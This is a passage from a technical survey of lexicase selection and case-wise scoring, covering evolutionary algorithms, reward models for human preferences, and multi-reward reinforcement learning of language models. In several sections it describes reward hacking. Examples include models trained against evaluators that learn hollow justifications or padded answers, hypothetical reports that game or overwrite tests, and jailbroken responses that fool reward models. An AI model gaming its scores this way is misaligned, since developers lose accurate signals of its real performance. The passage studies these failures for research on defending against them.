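| Friedman 1, 5% corrupted | 8.27 | 14.96 | 7.32 |
| Friedman 2, clean | 98.9 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Friedman 2, 5% corrupted | 209.6 | 994.8 | 261.8 |
| Friedman 3, clean | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| Friedman 3, 5% corrupted | 0.060 | 0.106 | 0.068 |

On Friedman 2, informed sampling had about half the error of random sampling on clean data and nearly five times its error on corrupted data. ROIDS avoided most of that added error but lost part of the gain on clean data. Random sampling, which doesn't require judging which cases are faulty, did better than ROIDS on two of the three corrupted problems. ROIDS also excluded 5% of the points, the same share that Geiger and colleagues had corrupted. Excluding only half as many gave slightly worse results on corrupted data.

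On real data, ROIDS had a lower median error than informed sampling on five of six problems, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. It also did better overall than removing suspicious points before evolution began. This may be partly because ROIDS uses the current population's errors to update its list of suspicious points every ten generations. A filter applied at the start can assess points only by how isolated they are, and may discard rare but valid ones.

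This remedy would not reliably exclude a test that rewards an exploit. A data point with a wrong value tends to have a high error throughout a run, but a faulty test's mean error falls as the exploit spreads through the population, so the test begins to look normal. Most of the population would then fail a sound test that catches the exploit, giving that test a high mean error, and ROIDS might exclude it instead.

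### Walls of different heights

A robot that has to work under varying conditions faces a problem similar to that of a program with many test inputs. In *When Specialists Transition to Generalists*, Moore and Stanton studied simulated four-legged robots that had to cross a wall to reach a target. The wall had one of 100 heights, from almost nothing to two thirds of the robot's leg length. Each height was a separate case, and the robot's score was its final distance from the target. Evolution adjusted the 336 weights of the neural network that controlled the legs.

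Their version of lexicase selection combined several of the variants already described. Each generation used ten wall heights. To choose a parent, the system drew five robots from a population of 50 and compared them on those heights in random order, treating results within 10% of the best as ties. In an earlier comparison, Moore and Stanton had found that lexicase selection reliably produced robots that could cross most of the walls, and that it significantly outperformed methods designed for this task.

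Those other methods also changed the wall height during evolution, but they selected robots by a single score. Changing the conditions was therefore not enough to match lexicase selection here, though it was in symbolic regression. But lexicase selection also compared robots on several heights within each generation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of avoiding an average. A tournament based on the mean distance over the same ten heights would test this effect more directly.

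Moore and Stanton then examined how the successful robots evolved over 5,000 generations. Early in a run, a few robots could cross walls of several unrelated heights but failed on most others. By the end of the best run, most of the population could cross all but the tallest walls. In the worst run, the robots had learned to cross only the shorter half of the walls. The final populations in both runs were mostly generalists, so lexicase selection had not simply preserved specialists.

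This change has two possible explanations. The early specialists may have passed on useful behaviour that their descendants combined, or they may have contributed nothing directly and only forced other robots to become good at every height to compete. Moore and Stanton expected to find groups of genetically similar robots that specialized in the same heights, but genetic groups did not differ in performance. Their data do not show which explanation is right.

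The number of ties followed the same transition. In the first 25 generations, many selections ended in a tie on all ten heights because all the robots were equally bad. Ties then almost disappeared until about generation 800 and became more common again as the robots improved. A developer could use a rise in ties as a sign that candidates had become good at every case, but would still need to inspect the tied candidates' behavior, because an exploit that passes every case would cause the same rise.

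### Cases that pull in opposite directions

A robot can learn to cross both low and high walls, but some goals conflict. In the extreme problem that Shahbandegan and Dolson analysed, improving on one case lowers the score on every other. Their theory predicts that strict lexicase selection fails if the population is too small for the number of cases. In 2024 they examined whether the tolerance of ε-lexicase selection changes this, using a simulation that skips the long periods when no candidate's scores change. An earlier study had found that the simulation's predictions closely matched real runs of lexicase selection.

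Each setting was simulated 30 times. Strict lexicase selection behaved as predicted, although it needed more time with more cases. With a fixed tolerance of 2 or 4 points, selection needed a larger population for the same number of cases. Setting the tolerance from the spread of the scores, as is usual, reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it.

To look for the reason, Shahbandegan and Dolson mapped the possible changes in a small population with five cases. Without a tolerance, every change led toward higher specialist scores, and the population could not go back. With a tolerance of 1, the population entered a loop that it could not leave. With a tolerance of 2, it could improve, but it could also lose its progress or become stuck. A tolerance lets slightly worse candidates survive, which weakens the pressure that turns a small advantage into a larger one. Shahbandegan and Dolson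 present these maps as a source of intuition, not a complete explanation.

In these simulations, an extreme specialist counts as a success, but a developer may prefer a compromise like the honest report in the earlier example. ε-lexicase selection puts less pressure on the population to move toward extremes. That is a disadvantage in this problem, but it could help such a developer, especially when the extremes are exploits.

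Most real criteria also conflict less severely. Shahbandegan and Dolson cite earlier experiments on standard optimization problems with five or more objectives, in which ε-lexicase selection outperformed NSGA-II, a widely used method based on Pareto comparisons.

### Splitting up a misleading score

A score can mislead an optimizer even if its highest value corresponds to the right solution. In a maze, for example, moving directly toward the exit may lead to a dead end. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) tested whether splitting the score into parts makes such problems, which they call deceptive, easier to solve. A robot in their maze earned points at each step for getting closer to the exit. They divided the maze into up to 64 regions and treated the total points earned in each region as a separate case.

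Splitting the score by region changes which robots can become parents but not what earns points, since the regional totals add up to the original score. A robot that makes unusually good progress in one region can win under lexicase selection, even if the rest of its route is poor. Under the combined score, a robot that gets stuck near the goal would beat it.

Boldi and colleagues ran each method ten times. Every version of lexicase selection with several cases found a route to the goal, but the version whose only case was the total score did not. MAP-Elites, which keeps the best robot found for each final position, also found a route but took longer. Dividing the score by time worked about as well as dividing it by place, which suggests that the exact division was not crucial in this maze.

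The result was similar for the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. This problem is deceptive because a tour that misses only one square may have little in common with a complete one. The score was the number of squares visited before the first mistake, and the cases were regions of the board. Performance improved with more cases, and lexicase selection with 16 or 64 cases found longer tours than MAP-Elites.

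The comparison with a single case probably exaggerates the benefit of splitting the score. With only one case, lexicase selection chooses every parent from the candidates tied for the best total, which is much greedier than tournament selection. Boldi and colleagues did not test tournament selection, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain against a less greedy method that also uses the total.

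A second version of the maze penalized robots for using energy. The aim was to find efficient ways to reach many different places, and the number reached depended on how the score was split. Every method also quickly found a trivial solution to the energy score, which was to stand still and use no energy. Splitting the score by place or time can't prevent this, because a robot that never moves has a perfect score on every part.

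## Experiments on reward models learned from preferences

Training a reward model minimizes its average error over many human comparisons, so preferences that only some people hold can disappear before the language model's training begins. Treating each comparison as a separate case could preserve them.

### What averaging does to mixed preferences

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study comparisons that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Their main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Information about Pell Grants, US financial aid for low-income students, matters a great deal to some users and slightly inconveniences the rest.

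Suppose an answer with this information is worth 10 points to low-income students and 8 to high-income students, while an answer without it is worth 2 to low-income students and 9 to high-income students. If 20% of students have low incomes, the answer with the information is worth 8.4 points on average and the answer without it 7.6. But a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, not by how much, and the 80% with high incomes prefer the answer without the information. The reward model therefore learns to score that answer higher.

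Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data on every pair of responses, the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by its average probability of winning a comparison with another response. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

### Comparisons as cases

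*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies lexicase selection to this problem. Its method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), evolves a population of candidate reward functions. A candidate passes a comparison if it gives the higher score to the response the person chose.

POPL selects each parent using the comparisons as cases, and skips any comparison that every remaining candidate fails. Once the new population is full, POPL adds random noise to the candidates' parameters and repeats the process. The same procedure can evolve policies directly.

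POPL produces a set of reward functions instead of a single one. In the grant example, if everyone compares the two answers once, a low-income student's comparison comes first in a fifth of selections and eliminates every candidate that scores the answer without the grant information above the answer with it. POPL does not require information about who made which comparison.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues justify the method by proving that, in a noiseless setting, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the comparisons from all the groups. The proof assumes that a group's best policy passes every comparison its members made and fails only those that conflict with them. No other policy can then beat it on one comparison without doing worse on another, because passing any of the conflicting comparisons means failing one of the group's own.

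This argument requires correct labels, and each group must also have judged the pairs on which the groups disagree. If low-income students never compared answers about grants, a rival policy could pass all the comparisons they did make and also pass the high-income students' comparisons about grants, so it would beat the low-income students' best policy outright on that data. The theorem also covers all possible policies, whereas lexicase selection compares candidates only with the current population.

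In small tests, POPL recovered the preferences of separate groups. In one grid world, some annotators wanted the agent to reach its goal through the top door and others through the bottom door. POPL produced policies for both groups, while repeated training on an averaged loss produced policies for only one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues hid the group labels during evolution, but they needed the labels afterwards to pick out each group's policies.

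### A test on jailbreaks

The language-model experiment used a data set from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which criterion the raters had used, so the criterion was hidden context.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues started from a preference model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained on this data. That model was based on Llama-2-7b, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model. POPL changed only the last layer, which converts the model's internal description of a response into a score. It evolved 1,000 versions of that layer for 100 generations. The researchers then drew 100 of them at random and averaged their scores.

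The main measure was the jailbreak rate. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. Each jailbreak in the test came with a safe response and a jailbroken one, and the jailbreak rate is the percentage of these prompts for which the reward model scores the jailbroken response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the percentage of ordinary test comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that raters found more helpful.

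| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| POPL, mean score | Both | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, 10th percentile | Both | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| B-REx, mean score | Both | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| B-REx, 10th percentile | Both | 27.8% | 50.4% |
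| Categorical DPL, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

POPL reduced the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to 17.6% and lost about two points of helpfulness accuracy. A low jailbreak rate isn't enough by itself, since the harmless-only model has the lowest rate but judges helpfulness no better than chance. POPL did more than shift weight toward harmlessness, because letting the harmless-only model make a random 35% of the decisions and the standard combined model the rest would give the same jailbreak rate with a helpfulness accuracy of only about 62%.

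B-REx, or Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, is the closest control for case-wise selection. It also generates many versions of the last layer, but it judges each by a single likelihood computed from all the comparisons. Its jailbreak rate was slightly worse than the standard model's. B-REx also searches differently from case-wise selection, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of keeping the cases separate.

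The strongest competing method to POPL was categorical distributional preference learning (DPL), designed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response. A response that is helpful but harmful tends to get a wide distribution, so scoring it by a low percentile penalizes it. In this cautious setting, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call fair, DPL had a jailbreak rate of 13.4%, against 15.0% for POPL. This small difference may not mean much, because their table gives no margins of error and DPL used a more cautious percentile. An advantage of POPL is that it can adapt an existing reward model in under an hour on one graphics processor.

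Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested only how each of these reward functions scored existing jailbroken responses. They did not optimize a language model against any of the functions, so the test shows whether a reward model preserves a preference that averaging would override, but not whether it resists reward hacking.

A test for reward hacking needs an optimizer that searches for responses with undeserved high scores, for example by choosing the best of more and more samples. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point at which the true reward begins to fall, which nobody has measured for POPL. Accuracy on fixed pairs is a weak substitute for such a test. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this accuracy may not match how well a reward model performs in best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement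 learning.

### When a comparison is wrong

Real comparisons are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects different values, and some comes from mistakes.

Suppose four people compare the same two responses and one of them chooses the worse response by mistake. The standard fit gives the better response a three-in-four chance of being chosen, so its score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The mistake makes the difference in scores smaller, but the order is still correct.

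Under POPL, whichever of the four comparisons comes first decides how the selected candidate ranks the pair. If the mistaken one comes first, it eliminates every candidate that ranks the pair correctly. The other three comparisons then have no effect, because all the remaining candidates fail them. The selected candidate therefore ranks the pair incorrectly in a quarter of selections, as long as the pool still contains candidates with each ranking when the first of the four comes up.

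A wrong label can also eliminate far more candidates than a correct one. If 900 of 1,000 candidates rank a pair correctly, a correct label removes 100 candidates and a wrong label removes 900. The skipping rule helps only when no candidate agrees with the mistake. If each comparison halves the pool, ten comparisons narrow 1,000 candidates to about one. About 90% of such selections would use only correct labels if 1% of labels were wrong, but fewer than 6% would if 25% were wrong.

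Repeated selection gives some protection against mistaken comparisons. A minority's comparisons follow a pattern, so a candidate that learns the minority's values passes many of them, whereas fitting one isolated mistake doesn't help a candidate pass any others. In the language-model test, averaging 100 reward functions probably reduced the effect of the remaining errors, and changing only the last layer limited how closely a candidate could fit them. POPL lowered the jailbreak rate even though the human data almost certainly contained mistakes.

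Consistent mistakes are harder for POPL to handle. If some raters always choose the longer response without checking it, POPL cannot distinguish them from a group that really values long responses, so it may preserve a reward function that a language model could exploit by padding its answers.

### Training for the worst-off group

Maximin training protects minorities in a different way, by optimizing the policy for whichever group it serves worst. If $J_g(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ for group $g$, the objective is

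$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;J_g(\pi).$$

In the college example, the worst-off group gets 8 points from the answer with grant information and 2 from the answer without it, so maximin training favours the answer with it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues that learns a mixture of preference distributions.

Maximin training aims to produce one policy that is acceptable to every group, while POPL keeps different reward functions for different groups and leaves the choice between them for later. Maximin training suits a developer who must release a single model. But it requires a way to identify or infer the groups and, as with any rule based on a minimum, the groups' scores must be comparable. It also does nothing to prevent an exploit that raises every group's score.

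### Trusting the lowest of several scores

One can also take the minimum over several reward models meant to measure the same thing. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested this with a large reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained five smaller reward models on its preference labels, varying only the random seed, and then optimized a language model against the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

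Unlike the POPL experiment, this one tested reward hacking directly. Coste and colleagues increased the number of samples in best-of-*n* selection up to 12,500 and tracked the large model's score. With correct labels, none of the three rules caused a decline. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, selecting by the mean score eventually led to worse responses, but selecting by the lowest score did not. Each reward model had already averaged over all the comparisons, so one wrong label could not decide a selection as it can under POPL.

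In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced the decline without eliminating it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented the decline. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models in experiments that included human preferences for summaries and for an assistant's replies. The ensembles were more robust than single models, especially if each member had its own pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. But taking the minimum score did worse overall than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

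Taking the minimum score across reward models also requires adjusting the models, because the usual training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 points to all of one model's scores for a prompt doesn't change which responses it predicts people will prefer, but that model may then never have the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that keeps scores near zero. Lexicase selection with one reward model per case would not need this adjustment.

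More recent theory treats the mean and the minimum as two ends of one scale. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the cautious reward

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are the scores of $K$ reward models and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose four models give a response 2 points and a fifth gives it −1. The mean is 1.4. The formula gives 1.32 when $\beta$ is 10, 0.43 when it is 1 and −0.84 when it is 0.1, and approaches the minimum of −1 as $\beta$ shrinks to 0. Using the mean amounts to ignoring the disagreement, and using the minimum amounts to assuming that the most pessimistic model is right.

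### Errors that all the models share

If the fifth model also gave the response 2 points by mistake, the formula would return 2 for every value of $\beta$. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did not prevent some exploits in practice, because all their members made similar errors. Language models optimized against the ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when the goal was overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

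Adding more models does not solve this problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies that are optimal for the mean score of an ensemble. As the ensemble grows, the true reward of such a policy approaches that of a policy optimized for the models' expected score, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. Any bias the models share remains in the expected score.

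Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much independent information a panel of judges provides. If $J$ judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as reliable as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only two. In one of their tests on real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5.

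Afrin and Shihab also proved that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge adds 2 points to answers that sound confident, the scores are the same as if those answers really were 2 points better. Low disagreement is therefore no evidence that the judges are right. The proof applies to any rule that uses only these scores, including lexicase selection with each judge as a case.

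They also compared the mean of five judges' scores with the minimum and four other rules. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems, and each rule chose one answer per problem. The five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. No other rule, including the minimum, was reliably better or worse than the mean. Only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among their 32 answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

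*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that a shared error can make accuracy fall during longer training. In its experiments, a language model was trained on mathematics problems and rewarded when an evaluator judged its answer correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications, such as claiming that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

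Averaging the judgments of four different evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy eventually fell again. The language model found formulaic arguments that most evaluators accepted even though the answers were wrong. The researchers did not test using the lowest of the four judgments as the reward. That might have delayed the fall in accuracy if one evaluator had kept rejecting these arguments, but it could not have helped once all four accepted them.

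Outside information was far more effective. When the researchers went back to a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable. With answers to only 1%, accuracy declined slightly.

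## Experiments that optimize language models on separate scores

Lexicase selection chooses parents from a population. POPL had a population because it evolved 1,000 versions of a reward model's last layer. Reinforcement learning usually updates a single language model, so there are no parents to choose, and it needs a number for each response that determines how strongly to reinforce it. To get around this, some researchers keep a small population of networks or prompts, and others treat the responses to one prompt as the population.

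### A population of networks

In an early experiment, *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* (Ding and Spector, 2023) combined lexicase selection with gradient descent to train image classifiers. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce an average error. Ding and Spector were concerned that a network could compensate for errors on some images in a batch by improving on others. For example, a network that classifies nine of ten images correctly can lower its average error by becoming more confident about those nine while still getting the tenth wrong.

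Gradient lexicase selection starts each round with identical copies of a network (four in the main experiments). It randomly splits the training images into four subsets and trains each copy on a different one. It then chooses one copy by lexicase selection, using single training images as the cases, and starts the next round with that copy's weights. If all the remaining copies get an image wrong, the method picks one of them at random. This saves time early in training, when every copy fails on most images.

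Ding and Spector compared this method with ordinary training on seven network designs, with three runs of each. On two collections of small photographs, accuracy on unseen images rose by 0.25 to 0.68 percentage points for six of the designs. It fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points for the seventh, a compact design called MobileNetV2. On pictures of street numbers, no design changed by more than 0.2 points. The gains in generalization were small, and the experiment did not measure reward hacking.

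The method would take a lot of compute for a language model with billions of weights. Each round keeps only one of the trained copies, so with four copies it discards three quarters of the training. Each copy also minimizes the average error on its own subset, so the method compares copies case by case only once per round.

### Lexicase probabilities as a training signal

GRPO already samples a group of responses to each prompt, and lexicase selection could use that group as its population. Training could replace each response's reward with the probability that lexicase selection picks it. Subtracting $1/G$, the average probability in a group of $G$ responses, would make the resulting values sum to zero, as GRPO's advantages do.

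The three reports from the earlier example show what such a signal would reinforce. H scores 0.8 on all four tests, K scores 0.4 on accuracy and 1 on the other three, and S scores 1 on accuracy and 0.1 on the other three.

| Training signal | H, honest | K, compensates | S, games one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score minus the group's mean | +0.14 | +0.19 | −0.33 |
| Strict lexicase probability minus 1/3 | −0.33 | +0.42 | −0.08 |
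| Static ε-lexicase probability minus 1/3 | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

GRPO would also divide the first row by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the numbers but not their order. With the mean, training reinforces K most but also reinforces H, the honest report. With strict lexicase selection, H gets the lowest signal because it never wins, so training would suppress it more strongly than either exploit.

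Repeated updates would make this worse. Suppose the model can write only these three reports and the groups are large. Copies of K then share three quarters of the selection probability and copies of S share the remaining quarter, however many there are of each. If K makes up more than three quarters of a group, each copy of K gets less than an even share and its signal turns negative. Training would therefore tend to settle on a mixture of about 75% K and 25% S. In genetic programming, such a mixture could supply parents for better programs, but a user who asks a language model for one report would get either K or S.

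The comparison favours lexicase selection if the honest report scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.8 instead. The lexicase signal is then +0.42 for the honest report, −0.33 for K and −0.08 for S. The centred means, in the same order, are +0.24, +0.14 and −0.38, so training on the mean would still reinforce K.

The result in the ε-lexicase row, which looks best, depends on which responses the model samples. If a group of four contains two copies of K, the semi-dynamic form gives H a signal of 0 and each copy of K a signal of +0.13. Copies are common when all the responses come from the same model, and training makes them more common.

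### Rewarding a set of answers

*Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write several answers in one output and rewards the whole set, instead of making separate responses compete. The model writes the answers one after another in the same text, so each can depend on the earlier ones. Every answer $y$ gets a score vector $r(y)$ with $d$ components, such as scores on individual unit tests or steps of a question.

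VPO then draws random weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ that are never negative and add up to 1, with every such combination equally likely. For each draw it finds the answer in the set with the highest weighted score, and it averages those highest scores over the draws:

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y \in S} \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k\, r_k(y)\Big].$$

In the experiments, each set $S$ had three answers, and VPO used 100 draws per prompt. GRPO compared eight sets for the same prompt and applied one advantage to the whole text of each set.

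Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved which sets of answers maximize this reward. They call an answer supported if it is the only best answer under some weighting. If the set is large enough to hold all the supported answers, every optimal set contains all of them, and therefore contains a best answer for any weighting. If the set is smaller, an optimal set has no repeated answers, increasing the set size always raises the best achievable reward, and at least one optimal set consists only of supported answers. The proof works because each supported answer is uniquely best for a range of weightings that has a positive chance of being drawn, so adding a missing supported answer always raises the average.

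The theorem describes the best sets but doesn't show that training finds them. It also leaves out some compromises. If two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a third that scores (0.49, 0.49) is Pareto-optimal, but under any weighting at least one of the other two beats it.

H is a better compromise than that. K has the highest weighted score under about 70% of random weightings, H under 29% and S under 1%. A set containing only K earns a reward of 0.850. Adding S raises it to 0.860, and adding H instead raises it to 0.880. VPO with two answers should therefore favour H and K, whereas training on the mean favours K alone. Adding S as a third answer raises the reward by only about 0.0005. Report U, which overwrites the tests and scores 1 on all of them, would earn the maximum reward of 1 by itself.

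These random weights are much more even than those in DALex, which reproduces lexicase selection by giving one case nearly all the weight. With 32 unit tests, the largest number in VPO's training on code, a given test receives more than half the total weight in only about one draw in two billion. VPO therefore gives little reward to an answer that passes only one test, whether it contains a valuable partial solution or an exploit.

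### Why random weights are not enough

The clearest results come from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model receives 20 paragraphs, cites the ones that support its answer and then answers. The score has five components. Four measure whether the model cited the right paragraphs, and the fifth measures how well the words of its answer match the correct answer. A fixed target weighting counts the answer three times as much as a citation.

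Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 300 other questions. In the table, best@30 is the highest score that any of 30 answers to a question gets under the target weighting, averaged over the questions. Diversity is the average distance between two answers' score vectors.

| Training method | best@3 | best@30 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one answer | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.054 |
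| GRPO, one answer, random weights | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.061 |
| Max@k, rewards the best of several single answers | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.175 |
| Multi-RLVR, three answers, fixed weights | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.814 |
| VPO, three answers, random weights | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.587 |

After training with GRPO, 30 answers to a question had only 1.33 different score vectors on average, so sampling more answers hardly helped. VPO produced 3.33 different vectors per question.

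Random weights alone made no difference to best@30. When the model writes a single answer, the expected weighted score is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_k w_k r_k(y)\Big] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}[w_k]\, r_k(y) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k r_k(y),$$

which is the plain mean of the components. The model in this experiment did not see the weights, so it could not write a different answer for each draw. DALex uses random weights successfully because each draw picks a winner before anything is averaged. VPO also picks a winner first, among the answers in the set.

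Multi-RLVR had the most diverse answers and the worst scores in the table, so diversity alone is not an advantage. Max@k is a stronger baseline for VPO, since it reached 0.802 with only one score per answer. Training for the best of several attempts therefore gives much of the improvement over GRPO, even without separate scores.

VPO also beat GRPO at best@30 on three other tasks: mazes, chains of linked facts and calls to software tools. Max@k scored slightly higher than VPO on tool calls, at 0.954 against 0.952. In the mazes, the untrained model scored higher than every trained one when given 30 attempts, at 0.714 against VPO's 0.593. Training improved the model's early attempts but removed some of the variety that helped later ones.

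On MuSiQue, VPO reached 0.779 at best@3. In separate runs, GRPO reached 0.763 with three times as many sampled outputs as VPO, so more scoring does not explain VPO's advantage.

These gains come with lower scores for single answers. In other MuSiQue runs, a single answer scored 0.735 after GRPO and 0.663 after VPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, GRPO also solved more problems on the first attempt, and VPO overtook it only as the number of attempts grew. VPO did better inside OpenEvolve, a program that evolves code written by a language model, on 32 hard problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. It kept finding new solutions over 200 rounds, while GRPO stopped improving early.

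VPO offers little benefit when the components almost always agree. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, a reward model scored responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the scores had an average correlation of 0.95 after VPO training. A single answer from the VPO-trained model scored 0.700, the same as before training, while one from the GRPO-trained model scored 0.741. With about 50 answers, the two models scored almost the same. Rubric criteria that a judge model tends to pass or fail together could cause the same problem.

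None of these experiments measured reward hacking. The test scores used the same components as the training rewards, so a trick that raised the rewards would have raised the test scores too. On MuSiQue, the researchers closed one loophole in advance by counting only the first four paragraphs a model cites, so that citing all 20 would not help. It is unknown how VPO behaves when a loophole stays open.

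### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO makes a smaller change to GRPO. Liu and colleagues compute an advantage for each reward within the group and only then add the advantages:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

A further step rescales the sums across the whole batch. Suppose there are two responses and two pass/fail rewards, and one response earns neither reward. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the other response earns both, so earning both rewards produces a stronger signal than earning one.

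GDPO does not fix every case in which GRPO loses information. In the earlier group, where two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, GDPO gives every response an advantage of zero, contrary to what Liu and colleagues write. The two rewards are exact opposites within this group, so their normalized values cancel. If a fourth response that earns neither reward is added, the values no longer cancel. GDPO then gives +0.63 to the response with the rarer reward and +0.37 to each of the two with the common one, while GRPO gives all three +0.50.

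Dividing by the standard deviation gives more influence to tests on which the responses differ little. Among H, K and S, accuracy scores vary less than the other scores, and this puts H just ahead of K. H gets +1.28, K gets +1.24 and S gets −2.51. If the group contains only H and K, every test counts equally, however large the difference in scores. K scores higher on three of the four tests, so it gets +1.41 and H gets −1.41. GDPO therefore still lets high scores on some tests make up for low scores on others, and including S can change whether training reinforces H or K more.

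Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calls, mathematics with a length limit, and code. On competition mathematics, it improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more responses short. GRPO's correctness reward on the mathematics task began to fall after about 400 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found no such benefit on MuSiQue, where GDPO scored 0.737 at best@3 and GRPO scored 0.741.

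In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues examined one behaviour that they call reward hacking. When one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model may concentrate on the easy one even if the developer gives that reward a low weight. They address this by counting the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. Models trained this way did better on the objective the developers wanted to prioritize.

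Such a condition would work well against K. If the other three tests counted only when accuracy was at least 0.75, K's mean would fall from 0.85 to 0.10, while H's would stay at 0.80. But the developer must know which test to put first, and that test must be sound. If K also contained the string that fools the accuracy test, it would get full marks.

Image captions offer a better check on exploitation, because the same captions can score well on one benchmark and badly on another. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an earlier model whose training emphasized captions that help answer questions about an image. Its score on a question-answering benchmark rose by 12.6 points, but its captions became about three times as long and its score on a benchmark of overall preference fell by 16.6 points. Training with separate rewards for correctness, coverage and language, normalized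 as in GDPO, raised the same two scores by 5.0 and 30.2 points.

That training also gave no credit for good language when a caption was much longer or shorter than a reference caption, so the improvement comes partly from better rewards and not only from keeping them separate. All three rewards relied on language models as judges, so a caption that fooled those judges could still have scored well.

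### Evolving prompts instead of weights

A developer can also improve a system by changing its prompts instead of the language model. Prompts take little storage and are easy to copy, so keeping a population of them is practical. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, that evolves a population of prompts using a selection rule close to lexicase selection.

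GEPA runs every accepted prompt on a validation set and records its score on each example. To choose a parent, it finds the prompts with the best score on at least one example and removes any that another prompt dominates. It then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt is best. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts, including feedback such as compiler errors, and writes a revised prompt. GEPA accepts the revision if its average score on a small batch of examples is higher than its parent's.

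GEPA favours specialists less than lexicase selection does, because it counts how many best results each candidate has. Among the five programs in the earlier table, it would choose C one time in eight instead of one in four, because C is best on only one case. It would also choose B one time in eight, although lexicase selection can never choose B. Among H, K and S, both rules choose K three quarters of the time, S a quarter of the time and H never.

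GEPA compares prompts on each example separately when it chooses parents, but it aggregates scores across examples when it decides whether to accept a revision. At the end of a run, it returns the prompt with the best average score.

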